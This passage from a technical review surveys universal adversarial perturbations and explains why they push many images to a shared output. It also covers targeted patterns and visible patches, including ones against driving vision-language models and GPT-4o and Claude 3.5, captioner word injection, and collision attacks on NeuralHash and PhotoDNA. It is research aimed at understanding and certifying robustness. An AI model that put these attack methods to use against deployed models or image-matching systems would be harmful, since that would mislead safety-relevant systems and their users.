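A second theorem makes this precise. It assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundary near almost every image has a curvature of at least κ. With r as the unit of length, there is then a universal pattern v no longer than √(2 ln(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ. For m = 100, δ = 0.1 and κ = 0.02, this limit is about 19 times r if every direction in the subspace is that curved, compared with 165 times r in the flat theorem for the same m and δ (own arithmetic). The second theorem also gives a stronger guarantee, because it requires v itself to change the label.

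The team then looked for such a subspace in LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the curvature of the boundary near 100 training images, averaged it, and kept the directions with the most curvature. Random vectors from a small subspace of these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images, though they were only one-fifth as long as ordinary random noise must be to fool it. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse. The 85% rate is also well above the limit of about half for flat boundaries.

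On CaffeNet, the universal patterns from the original search lie along strongly curved directions, although the algorithm was not designed to find them. Random directions were nearly flat. Different networks also seem to share some curved directions. LeNet's subspace overlaps with that of another small network, and a direction found on CaffeNet was also positively curved for VGG-16 in most of the examples shown. These shared directions would help explain why patterns transfer between networks. The many other directions in the subspace would help explain why training VGG-F on ten fixed patterns gave it so little protection.

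The evidence is stronger for LeNet than for the ImageNet networks, for which the team mainly shows cross-sections of the boundary. Both theorems address only whether an image's label changes. An image that leaves its own region along a curved direction could end up in any neighbouring region. Explaining why some labels dominate would therefore require a further assumption, such as the team's earlier guess that some labels occupy unusually large regions.

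### Disturbing the early layers

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a shared weakness inside the network. They searched for patterns that disturb one hidden layer as much as possible, assuming that the disturbance would grow as it passed through later layers.

For a small pattern v, the change in a layer's output is approximately J(x)v, where J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in the layer changes when each pixel value changes slightly. The pattern of a given size that makes this change largest is a singular vector of J(x). Stacking the Jacobians of a batch of images and computing the same singular vector for the stacked matrix gives a single pattern that maximises the total change across the batch. For 64 images at an early layer of VGG-19, the stacked matrix would take up about 30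 terabytes, but it doesn't have to be stored. The computation starts with some pattern, multiplies it by the matrix and then by the matrix's transpose, rescales the result, and repeats until the pattern settles. These steps need only the products, not the matrix itself.

The best patterns made from 64 images, with changes of up to 10 per pixel, fooled VGG-16 on 52% of the 50,000 validation images, VGG-19 on 60% and ResNet-50 on 44%. A pattern made from only 16 images fooled VGG-19 on 56%. In the paper's own comparison, the original algorithm reached about 20% with 128 images. So few photographs are probably enough only because the network responds to small changes in a similar way across very different pictures.

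The most effective patterns mostly came from early layers, which detect simple features such as edges, and the patterns themselves contain edge-like stripes. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* notes that such features are common across data sets and convolutional networks. That could explain why, in the transfer tests, the VGG-19 pattern fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet-50 on 47%, more than each network's own pattern did.

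However, the size of the disturbance was a poor guide to the fooling rate. On VGG-16, the layer with a singular value of 6,283 produced a pattern with a fooling rate of 50%, while a layer with a value of 1,166 produced one with 52%. Khrulkov and Oseledets see a rough match when comparing networks, saying that VGG-19 generally has larger singular values and higher fooling rates than VGG-16. But VGG-16 has the larger value in all four layers that they list for both networks.

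This method maximises the amount of change without favouring any particular label. In the paper's few examples, which use VGG-19, mashed potato was labelled "flatworm", a flagpole "letter opener" and a coffee mug "candle". The new predictions were also uncertain, with the top label's probability falling close to the runner-up's. Three images are too few to estimate how often the pattern pushes different images to the same label, but these three suggest that it tends to produce different labels.

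### Directions that belong to a class

Jetley and colleagues connect curvature to particular labels. The previous analysis averaged over boundaries of all kinds, but they took one class at a time, such as "frog", and measured curvature only where that class's region meets its neighbours. If the curvature account is right, a long enough step in a direction that is positively curved for frogs should move images of other things into the frog region. A step in a negatively curved direction should move frogs out of it, and a step in a flat direction should have no effect.

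They found all three effects. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, adding faint diamond-shaped stripes to a picture of a deer changed its label to "frog", and the same stripes worked largely regardless of the picture they were added to. Subtracting the stripes often had a similar effect to adding them, as the circle example suggests. Other classes had their own directions.

When the team plotted the frog score against the strength of the stripes, the curves for different pictures had nearly the same shape and differed mainly by a shift up or down. The score is therefore approximately the sum of one part that depends on the stripes and another that depends on the rest of the picture. The scores in the table above behave similarly, although the response to the stripes here is curved. A deep network can thus be almost additive along certain directions without being linear overall, and the geometric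 account predicts a shared output along those directions.

The network also relies heavily on the same directions to classify ordinary images. When the team discarded everything in the images except a small number of strongly curved directions per class, the networks often kept most of their accuracy. Keeping only the flattest directions gave much worse results.

A defence that removes the vulnerable directions should therefore make the network less accurate. Jetley and colleagues tested this on AlexNet by shrinking photographs to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail. The fooling rate of perturbations made for each image fell from 100% to 42%, and accuracy fell from 58% to 48%. Making the same perturbations ten times longer brought the fooling rate back to 88%, though they were still less than 2% of the average image's length (own calculation).

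The class-by-class curvature measurements come from small networks and small images, because the team used a simpler method based on DeepFool perturbations for ImageNet. The team also let the step grow until it took effect. The plots show that class directions exist, but not how many ImageNet photographs one direction could push into a single class at a budget of 10 per pixel.

### When the pattern outweighs the picture

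Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue that, to the network, the universal pattern is the main content of an altered image and the original picture is the noise, which reverses the usual description.

Their evidence comes from the scores that a network gives to the 1,000 ImageNet labels, just before it turns those scores into probabilities. They record the list of scores for the picture alone, the pattern alone, and the two added together. Then they calculate the Pearson correlation between the combined list and each of the separate ones. A correlation of 1 means that two lists rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The input with the higher correlation contributes more to the network's response.

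They first checked the measure on pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 out of 1,000 pairs, VGG-19 gave the combination the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases that photograph had the higher correlation. In the other 555 pairs, VGG-19 gave the combination a third label, and the two correlations were closer together, averaging 0.63 and 0.33.

They then analysed a photograph with several kinds of perturbation. With moderate random noise, the combined scores still had a correlation of 0.91 with the photograph's own scores. With a universal pattern aimed at "sea lion", that correlation dropped to nearly 0, and the combined scores correlated more with the pattern's own scores. The same was true of an untargeted universal pattern, but the difference was smaller. With perturbations made for that photograph, the photograph's scores had the higher correlation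 and the perturbations' scores had little, even though the label changed. These perturbations seem to work by combining with details of that particular picture, which a universal pattern cannot rely on.

The main analysis uses one photograph on one network, with other images, targets and networks covered in a supplement. One prediction was tested more widely. If images act only as background noise, the choice of images used to compute the pattern should hardly matter. On GoogLeNet, patterns computed from ImageNet photographs pushed 59.9% of test images to the target output on average, and patterns computed from three unrelated photograph collections pushed between 58.9% and 60.0%. Plain white images and random noise gave worse results, so the background apparently has to look like a photograph, and calling it "noise" is a slight exaggeration.

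This account predicts a shared output more directly than the others. If the pattern's scores largely determine the combined scores, most images should receive whatever label the pattern favours. Untargeted patterns dominate less, which also fits the earlier finding that they divide images among several dominant labels. However, the correlations describe the pattern's dominance but don't explain how such a faint pattern achieves it. The 2021 survey cites later work that attributes this dominance to networks' high sensitivity to high frequencies, meaning changes over very short distances in an image.

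The favoured label depends heavily on the network. When Zhang and colleagues moved their "sea lion" patterns between five networks, leaving aside the closely related pair VGG-16 and VGG-19, the patterns changed 35% to 60% of labels but turned fewer than 2% of images into "sea lion". Shared boundary directions could explain the changed labels, while the features that represent "sea lion" appear to be specific to each network.

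### What the patterns contain

Park and colleagues examined these features in more detail by comparing universal patterns aimed at a class with single-image perturbations aimed at the same class. They used a ResNet-18 trained on ten broad classes, each made up of six ImageNet categories.

When magnified, the universal patterns contain recognisable pieces of the target, such as birds or the heads of cats. Researchers cut 64 random patches, each 80 pixels square, from a pattern and tested each one alone to check whether the network responds to those pieces. The patches that sent the most images to the target also looked most like it, a property the researchers call semantic locality. Single-image perturbations have no such recognisable regions.

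Universal patterns also have some spatial invariance, meaning that they still work after being shifted horizontally or vertically. The success rate of single-image perturbations fell to the 10% expected by chance after shifts of more than eight pixels, while universal patterns still worked to some extent after larger shifts. Both properties fit the idea that a universal pattern contains its own features, whereas a single-image perturbation has to line up with the details of one picture.

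Universal patterns are recognisable, but in an experiment by Park and colleagues they contained less of what distinguishes a real bird from a real cat than single-image perturbations did. The experiment used a training set in which the perturbations were the only clue to the label. Park and colleagues gave each photograph a random new label, added a perturbation aimed at that label, trained a new network on the results, and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. The network scored 74.5% when trained with single-image perturbations and 23.2% when trained with universal patterns. Guessing would give 10%.

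Both kinds of perturbation therefore carry information about the classes, in faint regularities that networks use and people do not notice, but universal patterns carry much less of it. Some of this information is lost even when a pattern is computed from a small batch of seen images. Accuracy was 57.4% with patterns computed from eight images and 34.3% with sixteen, while the patterns only became clearly recognisable at about 64. Choosing similar images made little difference to accuracy, which was 23.9% with patterns computed from a single broad class and 27.1% with patterns from a single ImageNet category.

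A likely reason is that most of the faint regularities are useful only in combination with a particular picture, so a search over many pictures has to discard them. This leaves a smaller set of features that the network detects on almost any background. The team also found that universal patterns aimed at a class transfer to other networks less well than single-image perturbations do, which fits this explanation. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* reports that universal patterns generally transfer better, but that probably refers to any change of label, while Park and colleagues counted only images classified as the target class.

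### Evidence from 2025

The 2021 survey described research into why universal patterns exist as "still in its infancy". Later work supports parts of the feature account but doesn't compare it directly with the geometric accounts.

The repair method of Sun and colleagues comes closest to testing whether feature dominance causes this shared weakness. It trains networks to cope with the dominance that universal patterns cause, and this training greatly raised accuracy under attack. It should not have helped much if the dominance were only a side effect. However, the extra training may also have helped in other ways, and the comparison used patterns with a chosen target, so it is weaker evidence about why untargeted patterns produce dominant labels.

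*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers a possible mechanism for adversarial attacks in general. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions (superposition), so the directions for different features cannot all be perpendicular. A push along one direction therefore affects others, and an attacker can use this interference to strengthen the target class while weakening the original one. The paper presents evidence that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for this kind of vulnerability. It also predicts that attacks will transfer between models that arrange their features similarly.

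The idea could plausibly extend to universal patterns, because the network's arrangement of features stays the same from one image to the next. If so, a pattern that strengthens the same class on most images would push them to a shared output. Researchers could test this by measuring the interference between features in a network, predicting from it which labels will dominate, and only then computing an untargeted pattern.

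## Can an attacker choose the shared output, and for how many images?

An attacker who wants many images to share a label can choose that label and search for a pattern that pushes images toward it. The collapse rate can't be lower than the targeted rate, so targeted patterns are the clearest evidence of collapse on classifiers.

### Aiming every image at one label

Suppose the attacker has n seen images and wants them all to receive the label t. If p(t | x) is the probability that the network gives to t for image x, the search looks for the pattern v, within the budget, that makes this average as small as possible:

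L(v) = −(1/n) × [log p(t | x₁ + v) + … + log p(t | xₙ + v)]

Park and colleagues compute their patterns with this loss, the standard cross-entropy. An image with a 90% probability of t adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a 0.1% probability adds 6.9 (own arithmetic), so the search concentrates on the images furthest from the target. The attacker is now lowering the loss, which cannot fall below zero, so the cap that Shafahi and colleagues put on untargeted losses is unnecessary.

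The loss still rewards raising the target label's probability from 90% to 99% on an image that already gets that label. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) avoids this by comparing the target's log-probability with that of the most likely other label. An image stops contributing to the loss once the target is ahead. The paper also trains a second network to turn random numbers into patterns, instead of adjusting the pattern directly.

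*Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) adapts the original algorithm, which processes one image at a time. If the model does not yet give an image the target label, the method takes a single step that raises that label's probability, and keeps the step only if the model then gives the image the target label. Hirano and Takemoto computed each pattern from 40,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 10,000 others, using three target labels that Hayes and Danezis had picked at random.

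| Target | VGG-19, 10 per pixel | VGG-19, length 3,000 | VGG-19, length 4,000 | ResNet-152, 10 per pixel | ResNet-50, length 3,000 | ResNet-50, length 4,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| golf ball | 51.4% | 55.2% | 80.1% | 73.4% | 66.5% | 89.8% |
| broccoli | 48.0% | 30.5% | 59.4% | 69.1% | 46.6% | 73.9% |
| stone wall | 44.7% | 48.1% | 72.9% | 58.7% | 74.4% | 91.3% |

The columns with a limit of 10 per pixel come from Hayes and Danezis, who call these figures "error rates" but count only images for which the model gives the target output. The other columns come from Hirano and Takemoto and show results for unseen images.

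One pattern of the longer length sent more than 90% of unseen photographs to "stone wall", one of 1,000 possible labels. Random patterns of the same length sent fewer than 1% to the target label. The rates on seen and unseen photographs differ by at most 1.2 percentage points (my calculation), so the patterns didn't depend on the particular photographs used to find them.

However, that result allowed patterns with a length of up to 4,000, which is twice the original limit and longer than any pattern that stays within 10 per pixel can be. Hirano and Takemoto describe their patterns as almost imperceptible, but partly visible on whitish pictures.

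Patterns succeed less often when they must produce a chosen label. Hayes and Danezis provide the most direct comparison because they used the same method, networks and budget with and without a target. Their untargeted patterns changed 84.6% of VGG-19's labels and 88.1% of ResNet-152's on unseen images. The targeted rates in the table are 15 to 40 points lower (own arithmetic). However, the untargeted figures are fooling rates, which count a change to any label, and those changes may be spread over several dominant labels. Targeting therefore probably still raises the collapse rate.

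Tests on more targets give similar figures. With each pixel value changed by at most 10, *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) reported an average targeted rate of 52.0% over ten labels. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) raised the average to 66.6% for ten randomly chosen labels, and reached 74.7% for "hen" and 76.8% for "soccer ball".

It isn't clear whether some labels are inherently harder to target. Of the three target labels, "broccoli" was the hardest to reach on every network for Hirano and Takemoto, but "stone wall" was the hardest on every network for Hayes and Danezis. On CIFAR-10, Hayes and Danezis found "dog" and "ship" harder to reach on VGG-19 but not on two other networks, and Park and colleagues report that their search occasionally failed for "bird" and "cat".

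The starting images differ more clearly in how easily a pattern can push them to the target. As Hayes and Danezis allowed larger patterns on CIFAR-10, the targeted rate rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. They attribute this to a few images that the network barely classifies correctly, which need only small patterns, and a few for which the network's top label is thousands of times more probable than the target, which need the largest. A single rate such as 60% therefore doesn't show that some images are fairly consistently easier to push than others.

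Park and colleagues made patterns for ten broad classes, limited to 8/255 per value or a length of 6 on the 0-to-1 scale (1,530 on the 0-to-255 scale, own arithmetic). When they repeated the search for one class from different starting points, the patterns looked alike, with similar pieces of the target in different places. This casts doubt on the earlier inference that nearly perpendicular patterns must be diverse, because two patterns can contain the same cat's head in different corners and still be nearly perpendicular.

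### Visible patches

An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change can choose the output by altering only a small area of the picture. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown et al., 2017) describes a conspicuous patch that draws a classifier towards a chosen label in whatever scene it appears, and shows that a printed version also works.

A patch is limited to part of the picture, but its pixels may take any value. A patch covering 5% of a 224×224 picture replaces about 7,500 values. If it changes them by 100 on average, its Euclidean length is at least 8,700, more than four times the original limit for universal perturbations (own arithmetic). A patch also replaces part of the picture instead of adding to it, so all the altered pictures have an identical region. This makes a shared label less surprising than it is with a faint pattern.

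*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) placed patches on simulated bus shelters and billboards to make driving models give unsafe advice, such as "turn right" towards a barrier. Patches steered the model they were made for towards the intended advice in 78.5% to 89.1% of video frames, and steered a different model towards it in 64.7% to 79.4%. The frames show a car approaching the same spot, so they resemble one another far more than ImageNet photographs do. The result is therefore much better evidence of how long a patch keeps working than of whether it works across unrelated scenes.

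### Outputs richer than a label

Very different images can share a label even when the network represents them differently, so models that produce embeddings or sentences are a harder test of whether an attacker can choose the shared output. For these models, it matters whether a pattern forces one particular output or only prevents the correct one.

CLIP, a widely used pair of networks, turns pictures and texts into embeddings in a common space, where a picture should lie close to its own description. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, compute universal patterns against CLIP with changes of up to 12/255, using two different losses:

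- The untargeted loss makes the embedding of each altered picture as unlike that picture's original embedding as possible.
- The targeted loss makes the embedding of every altered picture as similar as possible to the embedding of one text that the attacker chose.

The untargeted loss pushes each image away from its original output without specifying a new one, so two images could move in different directions. The targeted loss pushes all the images toward the same output.

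To make the patterns work on unfamiliar models, Huang and colleagues use a pool of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP image encoders. At each step they use only a few, favouring those that the current pattern fools least and those they have rarely tried. They report that the patterns succeed more often on other models as the pool grows, even when each step uses only one encoder.

A targeted pattern can make CLIP give every picture the same label without giving them the same embedding. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the closest text on a list, and the attacker's text can be the closest without being very close. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. If two pictures each have a similarity of 0.8 to the target text, their similarity to each other can be anywhere from 0.28 to 1 (own arithmetic).

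*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* uses CLIP to find a pattern that pushes ordinary classifiers toward a chosen class. Its loss compares the direction in which the pattern moves an image's embedding with the direction from the text embedding of the image's true class to that of the target class. The search also varies scale, rotation and position at random so that the pattern does not rely on exact alignment. The attacker needs the list of labels but not the victim network or its training images.

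The best targeted success rates across 85 models were 85.1% on ImageNet, 92.1% on the object collection Caltech-101, 98.2% on CIFAR-100 and 99.4% on CIFAR-10. The paper also reports success rates of up to 84% on image search services and up to 80% on the 2024 models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Averages would be lower than these best cases. Still, the rates are far higher than in the previous section, where "sea lion" patterns made an unrelated network label fewer than 2% of images as sea lions. The features that stand for a class may be less specific to one network than that experiment suggested, at least when the attacker searches for them with a model as broadly trained as CLIP.

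In this paper's loss, a step from "beagle" to "teapot" removes what is typical of beagles and adds what is typical of teapots. It doesn't change what distinguishes one beagle photograph from another, so those differences could remain in the embedding even if every altered photograph received the label "teapot".

*LAMP* attacks models that answer in words. One of its losses lowers the probability of the correct next word, and another pushes the model's internal states away from those for the unaltered pictures. Neither targets a particular wrong answer, so a high success rate could mean that every picture produces a different mistake.

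*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) targets a particular sentence. It attacks BLIP, a model that writes captions, by minimising the loss for "a picture of a" followed by a chosen word. The attack changes 7 of the 577 pieces into which BLIP divides a picture, about 1.2% of the area. The changes within those pieces can be strong, which makes the attack similar to the visible patch.

Parekh computed each pattern from 20 photographs and tested it on 50 others from a different collection. With seven altered pieces, the success rate for eleven harmless words averaged 94% and ranged from 86% to 100%. With three pieces, it ranged from 10% for "wires" to 80% for "bottle". For offensive words, the paper gives an average of 96%, but the eleven rates it lists average about 93% (own calculation).

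The paper doesn't give its scoring rule, so it is less clear what counts as success. Its example captions include "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle" and "a balloon with a heart on it". Both contain the chosen word, but neither matches the search's target sentence, and the rest of the caption seems to vary from picture to picture. If success means that the word appears, the pattern controls that word but not the rest of the output.

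Parekh tested a single model, with full access to its weights, on 50 pictures, so each picture accounts for two percentage points. The preprint says that its harmless words don't occur in BLIP's training captions, which is hard to believe of "cake" and "bottle". Several of its references still have the placeholder "Author" for a name. The results suggest that a universal change can put a chosen word into most captions, but they don't show that many pictures end up with the same caption.

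### A different label for every image

*Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) shows that one pattern can make a network classify different images as different things chosen by the attacker, such as a cat as a tree, a tortoise as a plane and a house as a dinosaur, and that such patterns are easy to find. A pattern that makes the network classify every image as a golf ball can succeed by containing something that the network classifies as a golf ball, but this doesn't explain how one pattern can produce a different target for each image.

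The loss is almost the same as before. Each image xᵢ now has its own target tᵢ, and the search minimises

L(v) = −(1/n) × [log p(t₁ | x₁ + v) + … + log p(tₙ | xₙ + v)].

If all the targets are the same, this loss is the one for an ordinary targeted universal perturbation. Fort drew the targets at random from the 1,000 ImageNet labels and attacked a ResNet-50, using CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels.

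After 200 steps, the search could make the model give every picture its own chosen label in sets of up to about 160 pictures. In larger sets, more pictures reached their targets in total, but some did not. Fort suspects that the search then favours the easier pictures. As mentioned above, the loss also keeps optimising pictures that have already reached their targets while others have not.

These patterns change pixels more than the ones discussed so far. Fort does not limit the size of the changes, and describes the largest as "still pretty large" compared with the customary 8/255, even at the highest resolution. The number 160 therefore can't be compared with results from patterns limited to 10 per pixel.

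Several variations show what the number depends on:

- Resolution: larger pictures allow more simultaneous targets, and the number seems to grow with the logarithm of the width, though Fort judged this by eye. The Euclidean length at the end of the search was roughly the same at every resolution. Spread over a picture seven times as wide and high, a given length means changes one-seventh the size in each value (own arithmetic), which fits the smaller pixel changes that Fort found.
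- Noise: pictures of pure random noise were about as easy to steer as photographs. The effect does not seem to need recognisable content.
- Near-copies: Fort also made 64 versions of one picture by adding different random noise to each. With little noise, one pattern could not send them to 64 different labels. They behaved like unrelated pictures only when the noise was so strong that the network no longer recognised the original.
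- Ensembles: when Fort averaged the outputs of up to ten small networks, the number of pictures that one pattern could steer fell as the group grew.
- Random labels: a network trained on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels was easier to attack than one trained on the real labels.

The result for near-copies limits multi-attacks but not collapse to a shared output. Images that respond to a perturbation in the same way are hard to push to different outputs but should be easy to push to the same one.

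Fort also found one pattern that made the model label a photograph of a bird "nematode" whether the pattern was added once, twice, or any number of times up to 60. The label persisted up to about 160 additions, well beyond the strengths used in the search. The shared output therefore extended to new inputs, but all of them were the same photograph with different amounts of the same pattern added.

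### How many regions surround an image?

To explain the limit of about 160, Fort proposes a simple count. Imagine that N regions, each with a confident label, lie within reach of an image, and that the network has C equally common labels. A step into one of these regions gives the first image its chosen label with probability 1/C. If the same step gives each of the other images an independent random label, all n images receive their chosen labels with probability (1/C)ⁿ. With N steps to try, the attacker can expect at least one success if

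N × (1/C)ⁿ ≥ 1, which means that n can be at most log N / log C.

With 1,000 regions and 10 labels, for instance, the limit would be 3 images. The count works for any kind of output. For hash codes, C is the number of possible codes.

Fort uses the formula in reverse to estimate N, the number of regions around an image. With n of about 100 images and C = 1,000 labels, he gets 10 to a power in the hundreds. Taking n = 160 gives 10⁴⁸⁰ (own arithmetic). Because this estimate is derived from the formula rather than measured, it can't confirm the formula. A real test would change only C. With 10 labels instead of 1,000, the same N should allow three times as many images (own arithmetic).

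The independence assumption is questionable in two ways, which bias the estimate in opposite directions. First, the formula counts the regions around one image, while the attacker needs combinations of regions around all of them. Suppose there are two images and a pattern of two pixels. Image A's label depends only on the first pixel and image B's only on the second, and each pixel has ten settings that give ten different labels. Each image has ten regions, so the formula gives a limit of log 10 / log 10 = 1 image. Yet the attacker can give both images any of these labels by setting the two pixels separately. The same would be true of 160 images that each depended on a different one of 160 pixels.

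Real networks don't assign a pixel to each picture, but a space with 150,528 dimensions has room for a separate direction for each one. By the previous section's argument about perpendicular perturbations, a pattern with a length of about 660 could change the labels of 160 unrelated images (own arithmetic). Reaching chosen labels would take longer perturbations, but success on 160 images still doesn't require anything like 10⁴⁸⁰ regions around each one. The ease of the search also suggests this, because 200 small steps would be unlikely to find one rare success among so many unrelated possibilities.

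The second problem with the formula is that images respond alike. Under its assumptions, a pattern computed to make the model label some photographs as golf balls would do the same to only 1 in 1,000 new photographs. Hirano and Takemoto found rates between 55% and 90% on unseen photographs. The formula is a rough guide to pushing images to unrelated labels, but it badly underestimates how many can be pushed to the same label.

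### From a fixed set to new images

Fort's full success on 160 pictures does not show that a multi-attack affects any other picture, because the search can fit the pattern to the images it uses. The pattern had ample capacity for this, since specifying one of 1,000 labels for each of 160 pictures takes about 1,600 bits, and the pattern has about 150,000 values (own arithmetic).

If the targets are random, we can't test whether the pattern generalises, because a new photograph has no assigned label to compare the output with. Fort mentions a similar case in training networks, where a large enough network can learn a set of random labels perfectly. The network has memorised the labels and learned nothing it could apply to new examples.

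When all the images share one target, the question makes sense again, and the answer depends on how many images there are. A pattern that has to send 40,000 photographs to "golf ball" can't be tailored to each one, so it needs something that works on most backgrounds, as Park and colleagues' explanation in terms of recognisable features would suggest. That is presumably why Hirano and Takemoto's rates barely fell on new photographs.

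None of this stops an attacker who has a fixed set of pictures. Fort's results suggest that, with a large enough budget, the attacker could give every one of a hundred or more pictures the same label. Fort's experiments with separate pictures used random targets, but a common target should be easier because the pattern can then also use features of the target class.

### Proving an upper limit

Experiments give only a lower limit on what attackers can achieve, since a better search might find a stronger pattern. An upper limit requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the network's label for an image. If certificates cover 70% of a set of images, no universal pattern up to that size can have a fooling rate above 30% on the set.

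This limit may be far too high, because it lets the attacker use a different perturbation for each image. Two images that need opposite changes both count as vulnerable when checked separately, but no single pattern can make both changes.

*Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng et al., 2023) bounds each image's scores by simple linear functions of the shared pattern, then computes the largest number of images that a single pattern could possibly fool. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) trains networks to resist a shared pattern, which is a weaker threat than a separate perturbation for every image, because protecting against the stronger threat lowers accuracy more. Both papers work with small images such as those in CIFAR-10, so their guarantees don't carry over to the ImageNet networks discussed above.

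A limit on how many labels a pattern can change also limits the collapse rate. After the attacker adds the pattern, the only images with a given label are those that already had it and those whose labels changed. So if a proof shows that no pattern can change more than 30% of labels, and no label covers more than 10% of the images to begin with, the collapse rate can't exceed 40% (own arithmetic).

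## How does a perceptual hash work, and how easily can one image be made to collide?

NeuralHash uses a neural network much like the classifiers in the earlier sections, and researchers know it well because they have copied it from Apple's devices. PhotoDNA, the Microsoft hash that many online platforms use, has no neural network. Researchers have produced collisions in both kinds of hash, but almost always by altering one picture at a time.

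### From a picture to 96 bits

NeuralHash computes a code in four steps, which Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*:

1. The program resizes the picture to 360 by 360 pixels and rescales every colour value to lie between −1 and 1. This gives 388,800 numbers (own arithmetic).
2. A neural network turns those numbers into an embedding of 128 numbers. The network is a modified MobileNetV3, a compact convolutional design, with 1.8 million adjustable weights.
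3. The program multiplies the embedding by a fixed matrix of 128 by 96 numbers, which gives 96 scores.
4. Each score becomes one bit, 1 if the score is positive and 0 if it is negative.

The matrix defines 96 hyperplanes, flat surfaces that each cut the 128-dimensional embedding space in two. Each bit of the code records which side of one hyperplane the embedding is on. Together the hyperplanes divide the space into cells, and all embeddings in a cell get the same code.

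Suppose a hash uses an embedding of only two numbers, a and b, and computes three scores, a, b − a and a − 3b. A picture with the embedding (2, 1) has the scores 2, −1 and −1, so its code is 100. One with the embedding (4, 2) has scores twice as large but the same code, because only the direction of the embedding matters. The embedding (1, 2) points in another direction, and its scores of 1, 1 and −5 give the code 110.

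The network has to map copies of a picture to the same cell. Apple used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar embeddings to two versions of one picture, such as an original and a cropped copy, and dissimilar embeddings to different pictures. Apple has not said which pictures it trained the network on. The hyperplanes are random rather than trained.

With random hyperplanes, the share of bits in which two codes differ is on average the angle between the two embeddings divided by 180°. Embeddings at right angles differ in about 48 of the 96 bits. A cosine similarity of 0.8, which would count as close for many purposes, corresponds to an angle of 37° and about 20 differing bits. To collide, two embeddings must be very close, though not identical. They have an even chance of sharing the whole code when the angle between them is about 1.3° (own arithmetic).

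Different Apple devices sometimes produce different codes for the same picture. *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a post on the security blog Educated Guesswork, quotes the developer who first extracted the network as saying that small rounding differences add up over its more than 200 layers, so codes can differ by a few bits from device to device. This would be a problem for a system that requires exact matches, as the post says Apple's would. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* interprets Apple's documents as allowing near-matches too. An attacker would have to get all 96 bits right if the system requires exact matches, but only most of them if it accepts near-matches.

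### PhotoDNA

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009. It uses only conventional image processing and produces a 1,152-bit code, twelve times as long as NeuralHash's. Microsoft has never published the algorithm, but researchers run leaked copies of the program, which return a code for any picture without showing how it was computed.

PhotoDNA's 1,152-bit code is so long that only identical images are likely to match exactly, so a platform that uses it has to measure the distance between two codes and accept anything below a threshold. Microsoft has not disclosed the threshold or the kind of distance it uses. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* cites earlier research that recommends a Euclidean distance of 150 to 175. If we read the code as 144 numbers between 0 and 255, a distance of 150 allows each number to be off by 12.5 (own arithmetic).

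"The same hash" is therefore a looser condition for PhotoDNA than for NeuralHash with exact matching. To make many images collide under PhotoDNA, a pattern would only have to bring their codes within the threshold of one another, or of a listed code. But an attacker without the algorithm can't directly calculate which change to an image would move its code in the desired direction.

### What happened to NeuralHash

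In August 2021, Apple announced its plan to scan photographs on the user's device before they were uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. Within weeks, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a working copy of the network taken from iOS 14.3, and another user soon made two different-looking pictures that had the same code. According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021), Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the one it would use for the scan. The cryptographer Matthew Green expected the final version to have collisions as well.

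Apple never put the final version into service. It withdrew the plan after heavy criticism, much of it about privacy, and cancelled it in December 2022. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, but the company has not said what it is for. Apple updated the files on Macs around the end of 2023, also without explanation. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* notes that nobody has yet reverse-engineered the updated network, although anyone with a Mac can run it. The attacks below that use the network's weights all target the older version.

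### Collisions made one image at a time

Facebook researchers Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020) had already shown in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* that the problem extends well beyond one company's hash. They altered a picture until its code exactly matched that of an unrelated picture, both for three simple hashes that use no neural network and for hashes built on six image networks. The results for 256-bit codes were as follows.

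| Hash | Exact collisions forced | Accidental collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| aHash (compares each pixel with the average) | 100% | 0.2% |
| dHash (compares neighbouring pixels) | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| pHash (compares coarse light-and-dark patterns) | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| AlexNet | 94.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet (three sizes) | 100% | 0.0% |
| EfficientNet (two sizes) | 95.7% and 100% | 0.0% |

The simple hashes did no better than the others, so neural networks are not the only cause of the weakness. Educated Guesswork suggests a more general cause, which is that similar pictures get similar codes, so an attacker can tell whether a small change has brought the code closer to the target. A cryptographic hash gives no such feedback. The post's author is not sure whether anyone could design a perceptual hash that avoids this.

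A single image also gives an attacker a lot of freedom. With NeuralHash, the attacker can adjust 388,800 values and has to satisfy only 96 conditions, one for each bit of the hash.

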